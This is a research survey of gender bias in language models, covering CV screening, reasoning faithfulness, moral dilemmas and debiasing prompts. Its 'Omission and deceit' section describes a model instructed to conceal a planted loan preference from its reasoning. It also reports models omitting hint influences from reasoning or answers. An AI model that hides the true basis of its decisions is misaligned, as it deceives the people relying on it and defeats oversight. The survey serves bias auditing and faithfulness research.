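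Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026), in *Small Changes, Big Impact*, compared the hiring decisions of 18 models with and without reasons written first. They wrote 100 CVs for real job advertisements in Singapore and turned each into 40 versions without names or pronouns. Each version hinted at one of four ethnicities and at a gender through languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies. For example, building custom PCs suggested a man, and baking pastries suggested a woman. In one task, the models compared each version with the original CV, which had no such details. In the other, they scored every CV from 1 to 100, and the researchers counted how often each of the eight combinations of ethnicity and gender reached the top score for a job. The models did both tasks twice, once giving only their answer and once writing two or three sentences of reasons first.

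| Average over 18 models | Verdict only | Reasons first |
|---|---|---|
| Gap between best and worst group, direct comparison | 6.5 points | 7.2 points |
| Gap between best and worst group, top scores | 6.3 points | 7.2 points |
| Distance of the average win rate from 50% | 10 points | 11 points |
| Average share of jobs in which a group reached the top score | 30% | 24% |

Ideally, both gaps and the distance from 50% would be zero, and every group would share the top score for every job. All four averages got slightly worse when the models gave reasons. But some models improved while others got worse, and none of the four changes was significant in a test that counts how many models moved each way. For a significant result, about 14 of the 18 models would have to move in the same direction.

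The fall from 30% to 24% may have nothing to do with discrimination. If writing reasons made the models use a wider range of scores, ties for first place would become rarer for everybody. The gaps also mostly reflect ethnicity, and gender made a smaller difference. In the scoring task, the male versions ranked about one place out of eight above the female ones within each ethnicity, but in the direct comparisons, whether the male or female version did better depended on the ethnicity. Tan and colleagues therefore give good evidence that a short rationale doesn't reliably make screening fairer, but weak evidence about its effect on gender bias.

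### Step-by-step reasoning in tests of gender bias

In *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning*, Pearman, Osborne and colleagues (2026) studied gender directly, but used multiple-choice questions instead of CVs. Each question offered a stereotyped answer, one that went against the stereotype, and "cannot be determined" or similar, which was always correct. Five freely available models answered questions from four collections, once immediately and once after being told "Let's think step by step" and writing out their reasoning. The table shows the share of correct answers for two of the collections, the Bias Benchmark for QA (BBQ) and the newer SocioEconomicQA.

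| Model | BBQ, immediate | BBQ, with reasoning | SocioEconomicQA, immediate | SocioEconomicQA, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 43% | 76% | 22% | 31% |
| Mistral 7B | 64% | 95% | 65% | 79% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 98% | 97% | 95% | 93% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 99.9% | 99.9% | 97% | 93% |
| QwQ-32B | 97% | 99% | 85% | 68% |

Reasoning helped the two models that had done badly without it. On SocioEconomicQA, it hurt the three that had done well, and the score of QwQ, the only one trained specifically to reason, fell the most. Reasoning can also make a model's errors more stereotyped without changing its accuracy. On a third collection, StereoSet, QwQ was right 64% of the time both with and without reasoning, but the stereotyped share of its wrong answers rose from about 67% without reasoning to 85% with it.

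Pearman and colleagues suspect that some of the gains come from memorization. BBQ has been public for years, and some of its text appeared word for word in the models' reasoning. Openly biased statements appeared only in the reasoning about SocioEconomicQA, which the researchers say is newer than all five models' training data. If they are right, tests with well-known questions overstate how much reasoning helps with new ones.

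They also examined the internal activity of three Qwen models. *Attention heads* are components that control how strongly a model draws on each earlier word. Before a stereotyped answer, certain heads concentrated on the stereotyped word, and step-by-step reasoning made their attention more even. The researchers then trained small classifiers, called probes, to predict from a model's internal activity which kind of answer it would choose. Most probes were accurate both with and without reasoning. Pearman and colleagues conclude that gender bias remains in the model and that reasoning corrects it only superficially.

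The attention result fits that conclusion, but the probes support it less well. They predicted the answer the model was about to give. Even an unbiased model has to represent its coming answer somewhere, so accurate probes don't show that a stereotype survives when the model answers correctly. A better test would look for the stereotype itself in cases where the model declined to choose.

Three of the researchers labelled 257 reasoning texts by hand and trained classifiers to label about 27,000 more. The logic was sound about as often before biased answers as before correct ones. The only feature associated with correct answers was a statement that there wasn't enough information. This limits what the results can mean for hiring, where a screening model normally has to accept or reject a candidate and can't answer that there is too little information to decide.

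The best evidence that reasoning can reduce bias comes from a word-association task. Apsel and Jones (2026), in *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models*, gave models lists of words to pair with one of two groups. In the gender version, a model assigns a name such as Ben or Julia to each word about careers or family. The score is

share of career words given to men + share of family words given to women − 1

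On a scale from 0 (balanced) to 1 (perfectly stereotyped), Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 0.59 with reasoning off and 0.18 with it on, across 15 stereotypes about gender, race, religion and health. OpenAI's score fell from 0.41 with GPT-4.1 to 0.13 with o3, but these are two different models. Scores for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B hardly changed. The association of men with careers and women with family shrank more than almost any other.

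Reasoning did not weaken associations unrelated to social groups, such as the slightly negative connotation of the word "cause". This suggests that the models that improved did so by detecting a stereotype and avoiding it. A stereotype is easier to detect in a list that pairs Ben and Julia with careers and families than in a CV with a woman's name at the top, so the improvement may not carry over to hiring.

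### Omission and deceit

A gender swap test can show that a model left gender out of its reasoning when gender affected the decision. For this omission to be deceit, the model would have to register in some way that gender had mattered and then leave it out in order to mislead. Arcuschin and colleagues do not claim that models do this, but they argue that the omission undermines oversight whether or not it is deliberate.

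One of their checks shows why decisions and reasoning alone can't settle the question. They gave Gemma 3 27B hidden instructions to favour one kind of loan applicant and to keep this out of its reasoning. In 34 of 40 set-ups, the search detected the planted preference as an unverbalised bias. So the model could conceal a reason when told to, and the result looked just like the omissions it made without being told to.

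In some loan decisions, Grok wrote that an applicant's background was "irrelevant to financial underwriting". If the background affected the decision anyway, that statement is false and misleads the reader more than silence would. The search still counts such a dismissal as a mention, so it can remove these cases from the list of unverbalised biases.

Reasoning may also omit an influence simply because it is short. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a short text can't list every influence on a model's answer, and that an incomplete account can still be accurate. They gave three small models questions with a planted hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the answer, the reasoning failed to mention it at least 80% of the time. But when Gemma 3 4B tried each question 16 times, it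 mentioned the professor at least once in nearly 90% of cases. The other two models stayed below 50%, and extra attempts barely helped for hints in less natural forms, such as black squares beside the right answers. Brevity therefore explains only some omissions. Even in those cases, an employer may never see the influence mentioned, because employers normally see only one attempt.

The written reasoning can cause a decision without revealing the bias behind it. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) distinguishes information that reaches the answer through the written reasoning from information that bypasses it, and notes that reasoning can be necessary for an answer while omitting something important. Zaman and Srivastava found that hints the reasoning didn't mention still affected the answer partly through that reasoning. In hiring, a candidate's gender could make the model describe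 a gap in a CV more harshly, and that description could then lead to a rejection.

Researchers can separate the two routes by swapping the reasoning. In an invented example, a model accepts 30% of the women and 27% of the men. Researchers then give it the men's CVs again, with the reasoning it wrote for the women's versions and the pronouns changed to match. If it now accepts 29% of the men, two points of the three-point gap came through the reasoning and one bypassed it. The search by Arcuschin and colleagues can't separate the routes because it only compares decisions on complete inputs.

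### What a reader can infer

Employers may not see the chain of thought, since some products show only the final answer. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) covers 10,506 cases in which a misleading hint had influenced one of 12 reasoning models. In 55.4% of them, the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning but not in its answer, and in 11.8% it acknowledged the hint in neither. In *Lie to Me* (2026), GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, acknowledged hints in 93% of its reasoning texts and in none of its answers. A planted hint is easier to recognise as an influence than an applicant's gender, so these rates don't carry over to hiring, but they do show that an employer who keeps only the final answers discards useful evidence.

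When the full reasoning is available, a mention of gender is worth following up, but the lack of one is very weak evidence that gender didn't decide the outcome. Suppose that gender is decisive in 3% of a model's decisions, and that the model cites gender in 11% of those and in 2% of the rest. If the reasoning for a decision doesn't mention gender, the probability that gender was decisive falls from 3% to about 2.7%. If it does mention gender, the probability rises to about 15%, so gender still probably wasn't decisive.

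The reasons a model gives before a decision, like those it gives afterwards, are more useful as claims to test with repeated gender swaps. If a model rejects a woman and gives a two-year gap in her CV as its reason, but accepts the same CV clearly more often under a man's name, the gap was not the whole reason.

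## Gender in moral judgements

Language models also judge people's behaviour, for example when users ask for advice about a quarrel. In most tests, they judged women more leniently than men who had done the same thing, and found it more acceptable to harm a man than a woman. The size of these gaps varies greatly with the model and the question. Researchers often suspect that over-correction in post-training causes these gaps too, but some of the newest evidence doesn't fit that explanation well.

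### The same story about a man and a woman

In *Evaluating Gender Bias of LLMs in Making Morality Judgements*, Bajaj, Lei and colleagues (2024) tested ten models on GenMO, their set of 908 pairs of short stories. The main character was a man in one version and a woman in the other. The models, which included GPT-4-turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3.1 70B, are all outdated now. Each model judged the two versions separately, labelling the behaviour "moral", "immoral", "both" or "can't say" and giving a reason. The share of pairs with different verdicts ranged from 6% for Llama 3.1 8B to 24% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. When the verdicts differed, the woman got the more favourable one 63% to 88% of the time.

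In one story, a student looks for a video about the subject of a test and gets distracted by other videos. GPT-3.5 Turbo called this immoral when the student was Andrew, on the grounds that he was neglecting his education. When the student was Lily, it called the behaviour moral, on the grounds that moments of distraction are natural. In another story, Llama 3.1 70B favoured the man. It praised Josh for waiting outside Penelope's house to drive her to work, but faulted Ashley for waiting outside Mike's.

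GPT-4-turbo's verdicts differed in 161 pairs, about 137 in favour of the woman and 24 in favour of the man. The net advantage for women is

(137 − 24)/908 ≈ 12.4 percentage points

GPT-3.5 Turbo gave different verdicts in 218 pairs, more than the newer model did, but those verdicts split about 149 to 69, a net advantage of only 8.8 points. The newer model's differing verdicts were more one-sided.

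The net figure is the better measure of gender bias because many of the mismatches may have nothing to do with gender. In a side experiment, Bajaj and colleagues replaced the main character's name with another name of the same gender. GPT-3.5 changed its verdict in 14% of the stories about men and 12% of those about women. Such instability, like the random flips in the hiring tests, can explain many of the mismatches but not why they favour women.

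These percentages cannot be generalised to everyday moral questions, because Bajaj and colleagues chose scenarios that were likely to reveal a bias. They started with about 166,000 scenarios from three public collections and had an earlier model, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, judge each one for both genders. They kept those where it treated the genders differently or was unsure. A second round of filtering and a check by hand left about one scenario in 180. Nobody knows how often GPT-4-turbo would have given the two genders different verdicts on the scenarios that were removed.

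The filter may also have affected the direction of the results. If GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct already favoured women, it would have selected too many stories in which women are judged more favourably. This probably doesn't explain the whole effect, since the Llama and Mistral models favoured women at least as strongly as OpenAI's did. The filter was also unreliable. In the final test, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct gave different verdicts in only 18% of the pairs it had helped to select.

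### Seven experiments with GPT

Fulgu and Capraro (2024), in *Surprising gender biases in GPT*, ran three experiments on who might have written a sentence and four on moral dilemmas. For the first three, they wrote 20 pairs of sentences in the style of a young child, such as one about loving ballet and one about loving football. They asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o ten times per sentence to imagine the writer's name, age and gender. A girl counts as 1, a boy as 0 and a non-binary child as 0.5. The *inclusivity index* of a sentence is the average distance from the stereotypical answer:

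I = average of |stereotypical answer − actual answer|

A model's index is 1 if it attributes the football sentence to a girl all ten times and 0 if it always picks a boy.

| Model | Feminine sentences | Masculine sentences |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| GPT-4 | 0.04 | 0.31 |
| GPT-4o | 0.03 | 0.25 |

All three models attributed masculine sentences to girls far more often than feminine sentences to boys. The published significance tests overstate the certainty of this difference because they treat ten answers to the same sentence as independent. Averaging the ten answers to each sentence first lowers the t-statistic from 8.1 to about 3.4 for GPT-4 and from 6.9 to about 2.8 for GPT-4o. These values are still clear evidence of a difference.

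The models still reflected the stereotype. GPT-4's average answer was 0.96 for feminine sentences and 0.31 for masculine ones, so its answers depended heavily on the content, but a general lean towards girls raised both figures. The stories about workers similarly had a surplus of women, while the ranking of jobs by their share of women remained largely traditional.

GPT-3.5 chose a girl nine of ten times for a child who had drawn "a boy" as a self-portrait, and in five of those nine cases it cited diversity as a reason. Fulgu and Capraro see these explanations as a sign that post-training caused the asymmetry, but the evidence is weak because models often give reasons that did not produce their choices.

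In the fourth and fifth experiments, the researchers asked GPT-4 to rate its agreement, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree), that it is "ok" to harm one person to prevent a nuclear apocalypse. They asked each question about harassment 50 times and each question about abuse or torture 20 times.

| Act | Against a woman | Against a man |
|---|---|---|
| Harass | 1.00 | 3.34 |
| Abuse | 1.00 | 4.20 |
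| Torture | 4.25 | 4.74 |

Sacrificing one person of unstated gender scored 3.61. GPT-4 therefore objected more to harassing a woman than to torturing her or letting somebody die. The gender gap of 0.49 for torture is not significant, but with so few answers the true gap could be between about −0.3 and 1.2. The difference between abuse and torture is much clearer, because the gender gap was 2.7 points larger for abuse.

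In the sixth experiment, GPT-4 directly ranked the same acts by how wrong they are, and the gender bias disappeared. In 18 of 20 attempts, it put sacrificing a person first, then torture, abuse and harassment, with no distinction between male and female victims. For this reason, Fulgu and Capraro call the bias in the dilemmas implicit. The ranking also differs from the dilemmas in listing "a woman" and "a man" side by side, which makes it easy for a model to recognise a question about equal treatment.

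Harassing somebody is an odd way to stop a nuclear war, so the last experiment used a more coherent story. A bomb disposal expert, Andrew or Amanda, can disarm a bomb only by violently inducing stress in an innocent person, Adam or Anna. The paper's averages and regression results give these ratings for whether the violence is acceptable:

| Expert | Victim is Anna | Victim is Adam |
|---|---|---|
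| Andrew | 1.75 | 3.85 |
| Amanda | 3.10 | 6.40 |

Changing the victim from Anna to Adam added 2.1 or 3.3 points, depending on the expert's gender, and changing the expert from Andrew to Amanda added 1.35 or 2.55 points, depending on the victim's gender. The largest difference, 4.65 points, was between a man hurting a woman and a woman hurting a man.

### The same questions in 2026

*Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* repeats the sentences and the questions about abuse and torture with ten newer models, 50 times per dilemma. Each gap below is the rating for a male victim minus the rating for a female victim. The last column shows which gender each model clearly overused when imagining who wrote the sentences.

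| Model | Abuse gap | Torture gap | Lean in the sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6 | 6.00 | 1.80 | boys |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.52 | 0.00 | girls |
| GPT-5.5 | 5.06 | 4.22 | none |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.13 | 0.26 | boys |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 1.68 | 0.04 | none |
| Mistral Small 4 | 0.66 | 1.36 | girls |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.27 | 0.10 | none |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.00 | 0.00 | none |
| Microsoft Copilot | 0.00 | 0.00 | none |
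| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 0.00 | 0.00 | boys |

Six models rated abusing a man as clearly more acceptable than abusing a woman, and none showed the reverse. Mistral's gap on abuse could be due to chance. A gap of zero does not necessarily mean that a model has no preference. Llama 4 Scout and Copilot answered 1 to every question and DeepSeek always answered 7, so their ratings could not have shown a preference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 likewise gave torture a 7 for both sexes.

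Refusals make Claude Fable 5's abuse gap look smaller. The model declined to answer 16 of the 50 questions about abusing a woman and none of those about abusing a man. If each refusal counted as "strongly disagree", the gap would be about 1.5 points instead of 0.27.

Havinga (2026), in *When the Top Answer Decides*, tested six *decision models*, which return a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text, so that software can act on the result. He varied the wording and added four other emergencies, including a pandemic and a kidnapped child. The six models, five emergencies and four acts (insulting, harassing, abusing and torturing) gave 120 comparisons. The average rating was higher for a male victim in every comparison, although some gaps were tiny.

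In the story about the bomb expert, the contrast was between 0 and 0.88 points in the decision models, compared with 4.65 in GPT-4. Reading probabilities instead of written answers doesn't explain the drop, because Qwen3.8-27B, an ordinary chat model, had a contrast of only 0.40 when it wrote its answers out. The same model's gap for harassment was 1.80.

One possible reason is that "harass" and "abuse" are vague. In ordinary text, "abuse a woman" may often mean domestic or sexual violence, while "abuse a man" may suggest something milder. A model could rate the two differently because it treats them as different acts. The bomb story describes the act in detail, so it is less open to different interpretations. Researchers could test this idea by specifying the same injury in every dilemma.

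### Fair and unfair claims

Most of these tests include only men and women. Fernandes, Santos and Vaz-de-Melo (2026), in *Widespread Gender and Pronoun Bias in Moral Judgments Across LLMs*, added non-binary people. They took 550 sentences about what somebody deserves, half of them fair and half unfair according to human labels. An example of a fair one is that the speaker deserves a raise for working hard. They rewrote each sentence with different pronouns and gender markers and had nine models from six families label every version fair or unfair. Their measure is the *statistical parity difference*:

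SPD(A → B) = share of group B's sentences judged fair − share of group A's sentences judged fair

If a model calls 60% of the sentences about women fair and 50% of those about men, SPD(women → men) is −0.10. (One sentence in the paper explains the sign the other way round, but the results follow the formula.)

All nine models were less likely to judge a claim fair when a man made it than when a woman made the same claim. The difference ranged from 2.4 percentage points for a small DeepSeek model to 14 for Gemma 2 27B. Most models favored non-binary people most. Grok 4 Fast, the most accurate model, judged their claims fair 24 percentage points more often than those of men and women combined.

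Most of this bias is not visible from accuracy alone. Grok correctly judged 74% of the sentences with non-binary people, 75% of those with men and 77% of those with women. A model that is too lenient accepts unfair claims, while one that is too harsh rejects fair ones, so opposite biases can lead to almost the same accuracy.

The wording probably accounts for some of the gap. Many versions contain a phrase such as "as a man", and saying that somebody deserves a raise "as a man" can sound like saying he deserves it because he is male. Versions with only "he" or "she" avoid this problem, but the averages combine both kinds. In the third person, the non-binary versions also state the person's gender explicitly, while a pronoun is enough for men and women.

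### Advice to people who behave badly

In *Harsher on Male?*, Si, Wang and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,298 scenarios in which a user describes their own misconduct, such as spending shared money without permission or listening to a partner's private recordings, and asks for an opinion. They used this format because people who ask a chatbot about a conflict usually want more than a one-word verdict. Ten models, including GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Pro, answered a male and a female version of each scenario, and another model scored the answers.

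In conflicts between couples, the answers fully blamed male users 23 percentage points more often than female users. For GPT-5.4, the rates were 90% for men and 68% for women. Answers to men also had about three more punitive words on average, and answers to women were slightly more sympathetic. For conflicts in public or at work, the difference in full blame was only about 6 percentage points.

In the scenarios about couples, the male user has a girlfriend and the female user has a boyfriend, so the partner's gender changes along with the user's. A model that is more protective of injured women would blame the man more, even if it judged male and female wrongdoers alike. The public scenarios change only the user's gender, so they are a cleaner test of how models treat wrongdoers. But they also give models less of a relationship to interpret, so it isn't clear which of these differences makes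 the gap smaller.

Gemini 3 Pro, one of the biased models, did most of the scoring, but replacing it with GPT-5.4 reversed very few gaps. Three people compared 200 pairs of answers without being told the user's gender, and their majority judgement agreed with the automatic scores in 76% to 83% of cases. The scores therefore seem to reflect real differences in the text.

### Choosing who lives

Many researchers test moral judgement with the Moral Machine, a set of dilemmas in which a self-driving car cannot avoid a fatal crash and must hit one group or another. In *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026), the scenarios vary nine factors, including age, gender and the number of people. The effect of a factor is the average change in the probability of a choice when only that factor changes. If a model spares women 55% of the time and otherwise identical men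 45% of the time, the effect of gender is 10 percentage points. *Exploring Persona-dependent LLM Alignment for the Moral Machine Experiment* (2025) likewise defines a positive gender effect as a preference for sparing women.

People have a slight preference for sparing women in these dilemmas. Fulgu and Capraro cite a 2024 study by Takemoto in which GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 showed a stronger preference. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* reports that, among 19 models compared by Jin and colleagues, those that deviated most from human preferences were especially protective of women. In the example by Mayne and colleagues, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 also spared the women, whichever way the car had to go to do so.

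*Utility Engineering* (2025) uses choices between outcomes to calculate exchange rates between lives. It fits a curve for the value a model places on N lives of one kind:

U(N) = a + b × log N

As an invented example, suppose that b is 1 for both sexes and that a is 0.4 higher for women. The model then values one woman's life as much as e^0.4, or about 1.5, men's lives. In the published results, GPT-4o also values lives differently by nationality, placing lives in the United States below lives in China, and lives in China below lives in Pakistan. A special concern for women can't explain that ranking, so unequal values for lives evidently have other causes too.

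Forcing a model to choose exaggerates small preferences, as it does when the model compares two equal CVs. The preference for women is slight in less extreme conflicts. In *Do Gender Cues Affect LLM Value Trade-offs?*, which covers disputes in families, schools and workplaces, outcomes favoured the woman in 52% to 55% of cases across seven models.

### Before and after post-training

Si and colleagues also tested Qwen3 4B, a small open model, before and after post-training. The table shows how often its answers put all the blame on the user.

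| Version | Couples, male user | Couples, female user | Public, male user | Public, female user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 19% | 12% | 51% | 41% |
| First assistant | 41% | 17% | 44% | 42% |
| Later assistant | 49% | 23% | 65% | 52% |
| Later reasoning model | 72% | 33% | 56% | 49% |

The base model was already harsher on men in both settings. Post-training greatly widened the gap for couples but did not consistently change the gap for public conflicts. The base model's bias also depended on the measure, since it used more punitive words for women than for men in the scenarios about couples.

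Havinga also found a gap in a base model. Qwen3.5-4B-Base rated harassing a man 0.59 points more acceptable than harassing a woman, averaged over the five emergencies. Kev, a decision model built on it, had a gap of 1.09. Kev's developer trained it to choose between options but did not train it for fairness, so a gap can apparently grow during later training without any attempt to correct a bias. The comparison is uncertain because the margins of error overlap and the base model failed some basic checks.

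Even a gap in a base model could come from assistant-style training, because the training data for some base models, such as OLMo 3's, includes instruction data.

### Three explanations

Fulgu and Capraro favour over-correction as the explanation. They suggest that developers taught the models to take discrimination and violence against women seriously but paid less attention to discrimination and violence against men. If so, the bias should appear during post-training and be strongest for acts central to debates about gender equality, such as harassment. The models might also favour other groups that developers want to protect.

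A *protective stereotype* is the belief that women are more vulnerable and less to blame than men. Psychologists call a related human attitude benevolent sexism, because it is well-meaning but paternalistic. A model could learn this stereotype from ordinary text before post-training. The stereotype should then affect the model's judgements about torture as well as harassment, and it would be compatible with traditional beliefs about men's and women's jobs.

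The models may also copy *human moral preferences* found in their training data. *Gender bias across LLMs is common and highly heterogeneous* cites experiments by FeldmanHall and colleagues in which people were more willing to sacrifice a man than a woman and punished women more mildly. This explanation overlaps with the previous one, since people hold the protective stereotype too, but it makes the narrower prediction that models should have roughly the same biases as people and none where people have none.

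| Result | Over-correction | Protective stereotype | Human preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4's gap is much larger for abuse than for torture | fits | fits poorly | unclear |
| GPT-5.5 has a large gap for torture too | fits poorly | fits | unclear |
| Base models already have gaps | fits poorly | fits | fits |
| Post-training widens the gap in blame for couples | fits | unclear | fits poorly |
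| GPT-4 is more lenient towards Amanda than Andrew | unclear | fits | fits poorly |
| Most models favour non-binary people over women | fits | fits poorly | unclear |

No single explanation fits all the results. The abuse and torture results were the best argument for the over-correction explanation in 2024, and the average gap in the ten newer models is still larger for abuse (2.1 points) than for torture (0.8). But GPT-5.5's torture gap of 4.2 points doesn't fit the idea that the bias is limited to acts prominent in debates about equality. The difference between abuse and torture could also arise without any over-correction, because "abuse" is a vague word.

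Fulgu and Capraro give a better argument that GPT-4 did not simply copy human preferences. Only 13% of participants in a study they cite considered rape worse than homicide, so probably few people share GPT-4's judgement that harassing a woman is less acceptable than sacrificing a life. They also cite an experiment by Capraro and Sippel in which the decision-maker's gender did not affect how people judged such dilemmas, though it strongly affected GPT-4's judgements. Human preferences may explain the direction of the bias, but something else must have made it larger.

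The direct ranking doesn't help decide between the explanations, although Fulgu and Capraro take it as support for over-correction. A model would produce the same result if it learned a protective stereotype from its training text and then learned in post-training to endorse equality when asked about it. Four of Havinga's six models also mostly answered "equal" when he asked whether harassing a man or a woman was worse.

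The preference for non-binary people is harder to explain with a stereotype about women. Over-correction is one possible explanation. Fernandes and colleagues suggest another, that the models associate non-binary people with fairness because texts about them often discuss equality and justice. They did not test this, and such an association could form before post-training.

The most plausible account is that models learn some protectiveness towards women from human text, and that post-training strengthens it in certain models and situations. Nobody has traced these verdicts to particular training examples, so it is still unknown whether post-training has this effect because developers tried to correct a bias.

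### Whether moral and occupational bias share a cause

The occupational studies found both a general lean towards one gender and a sorting of jobs by gender, and the moral findings are more like the general lean. Some similarities suggest a common cause. Post-training made OLMo 3 write about women more often and made Qwen3 4B relatively harsher on men in conflicts between couples, and several CV audits found a preference for women.

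The ten models from 2026 answered both the dilemmas and the questions about who wrote the sentences. Their lean towards girls was almost uncorrelated with the size of their abuse gaps (about −0.02, calculated from the published averages). Qwen3.6, for example, had the largest abuse gap and never attributed a masculine sentence to a girl. If one cause made models imagine girls and protect women, the models with the strongest lean towards girls should also have the largest abuse gaps. This test is rough, since a moderate correlation could easily go undetected with only ten models, three of which gave the same answer to every dilemma, but a single strong cause is unlikely.

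Havinga also found that a preference for women can coexist with traditional stereotypes. Five of his six models were more likely to decide in a woman's favour, for example by granting a loan or a visa, but by no more than 1.5 percentage points on average. He also gave the models ambiguous questions from the Bias Benchmark for QA, such as which of two latecomers, a man and a woman, was the secretary. When the five open models named a person anyway, they chose the one who fitted the stereotype 59% to 81% of the time.

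A protective stereotype could connect some of these findings, because people who believe women need protection often also hold traditional ideas about women's work. But it can't explain why many models write about so many women in mostly male jobs. Over-correction could explain that, but not why the same models still rank the jobs in a traditional order.

A better test would follow one model through its training. Researchers could give the published OLMo 3 checkpoints the moral dilemmas, the job stories and a set of matched CVs. If the gaps in all three appeared at the same stage, and removing the same training examples reduced all of them, that would be good evidence of a common cause.

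## What instructions, anonymous CVs and changes inside the model achieve

A remedy can look successful just because the test asks about gender openly. In *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025) first gave GPT-4 three standard bias tests and found almost no bias. On ambiguous questions from the Bias Benchmark for QA, 98% of the time it correctly answered that there was not enough information, and it overwhelmingly rejected statements such as "women are bad at managing people". The researchers then gave GPT-4 and seven other models two tasks in which the stereotype was less obvious.

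The word-association task works like the one Apsel and Jones used to test reasoning. A model writes one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each word in a list, and the score is 0 for no association and 1 for a perfect stereotype. In one published answer, GPT-4 divided 14 school subjects between "girl" and "boy". Five of the seven subjects it assigned to "girl" were arts or humanities, and five of the seven it assigned to "boy" were sciences, so the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1 ≈ 0.43.

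The paired decision task uses the same stereotypes. A model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple, and then suggests who should lead a workshop on weddings and who should lead one on management.

The eight models, from 2023 and early 2024, were two from OpenAI, two Claude 3 models and four versions of Llama. All eight linked science with boys, and on average they also linked women with the home and with words suggesting a lack of power. In the career decisions, every model except the smallest Llama 2 tended to give Ben the management workshop. The decisions were less stereotyped than the word associations.

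For GPT-4, a one-point increase in the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by 2.68, averaged over stereotypes about gender, race, religion and health. That would raise a 50% chance to 73%. But Bai and colleagues measured this link by putting both tasks in one prompt, so GPT-4's word list was already in the text when it made the decision. Some of the correlation may therefore come from a tendency to stay consistent with that list. The decisions were also forced choices, which exaggerate small preferences. When GPT-4 judged one person at a time, it approved of female students studying science about 91% of the time and humanities 100% of the time.

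More recent models show a similar contrast. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) reports that when the text only hinted at people's social groups, the accuracy of eight freely available models on ambiguous questions fell by an average of 60 percentage points, to between 17% and 40%. Passing a direct test is therefore weak evidence that a remedy works. Comparing a model's decisions before and after a gender swap is a better check.

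### Telling a model to be fair

The easiest remedy is to add a sentence to the prompt. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* compares two such additions. One was a request for a reason, and the other was an instruction to uphold the company's values of diversity, equity and inclusion by judging candidates fairly. Seven older models, including GPT-4 and several versions of Llama 2, evaluated 120 CVs under many different names. They produced a rating, a hiring decision and a proposed salary for each candidate.

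Neither addition reduced the gender gaps consistently. The study's most extreme figures, Llama 2 13B's threefold preference for hiring women and Mistral's pay ratio of 89 cents to the dollar, come from prompts with such additions. Chance probably inflated both figures, since they were picked out of a large number of combinations. Across all industries, Mistral's pay gap was under 3 cents.

The study also measures success poorly. It defines bias as 1 − p, where p is the probability of getting a difference at least as large by chance if gender had no effect. With thousands of answers, small and large gaps can both give a p close to zero, and so a bias score close to 1. A remedy could therefore halve the gap and hardly change the score. The clearest effect of asking for reasons was that the models became 15% to 40% less likely to hire anyone, whether a man or a woman.

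*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* tests a more specific instruction on newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The researchers converted 60 American CVs to the standard Japanese format and gave each one 12 male and 12 female Japanese names in turn. Five models scored the candidates from 1 to 10. In one condition, the prompt included an instruction in Japanese to disregard the candidate's name and gender completely and not to infer gender from the name.

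Women scored 0.16 points higher without the instruction and 0.14 points higher with it. The statistical model's estimates of the instruction's effect range from a reduction of 0.07 points to an increase of 0.02. The instruction might therefore remove up to two fifths of the gap, but clearly not all of it. The researchers tried only one wording of the instruction.

Asking a model to imagine that it doesn't know the gender works no better. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) compares models' decisions with those they make when the prompt leaves out race and gender. A Qwen model favoured women, and its preference became slightly stronger when the prompt told it to ignore race and gender, or to estimate what it would have decided without knowing them. This may be because the name stays in the text, so to follow the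 instruction a model would have to work out how the name changes its judgement and undo exactly that change.

Assigning the model a fair-minded role has mixed results too. In the salary experiments by Keita and colleagues, one role was a senior expert who had formal ethics or fairness training and used standardised methods. Three models showed a smaller pay gap in this role than as an ordinary recruiter, and two showed a larger one. In the Bocconi study, an instruction to be neutral barely changed the scores, while an instruction to favour women overcorrected. Sivakumar and colleagues tested several anti-bias prompts and found that none worked consistently across models, tasks and social groups.

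### Company details bring the gap back

Some earlier studies reported that anti-bias prompts worked well. Karvonen and Marks (2025) suspected that those tests were too simple. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, they gave each of 111 real CVs from information technology names and pronouns that suggested a Black or white man or woman, then asked a model to decide whether to interview the applicant.

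Every prompt included one of four anti-bias instructions. The shortest was a reminder that discrimination is illegal, and another prohibited favouring historically disadvantaged groups as well as discriminating against them. The realistic version of the prompt also named a company and its locations and quoted the description of its culture from its careers page. The table shows women's interview rate minus men's, in percentage points, averaged over the four instructions. The last column shows the gap after Karvonen and Marks changed the models internally, which was possible only for the four models with freely available weights.

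| Model | Simple prompt | With details about Meta | With details, after the internal change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.2 | 0.3 | −0.5 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.2 | 2.0 | 1.1 |
| Mistral Small 24B | −0.3 | 6.8 | 2.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.7 | 2.6 | not possible |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.1 | 4.9 | not possible |
| GPT-4o | 3.8 | 6.1 | not possible |

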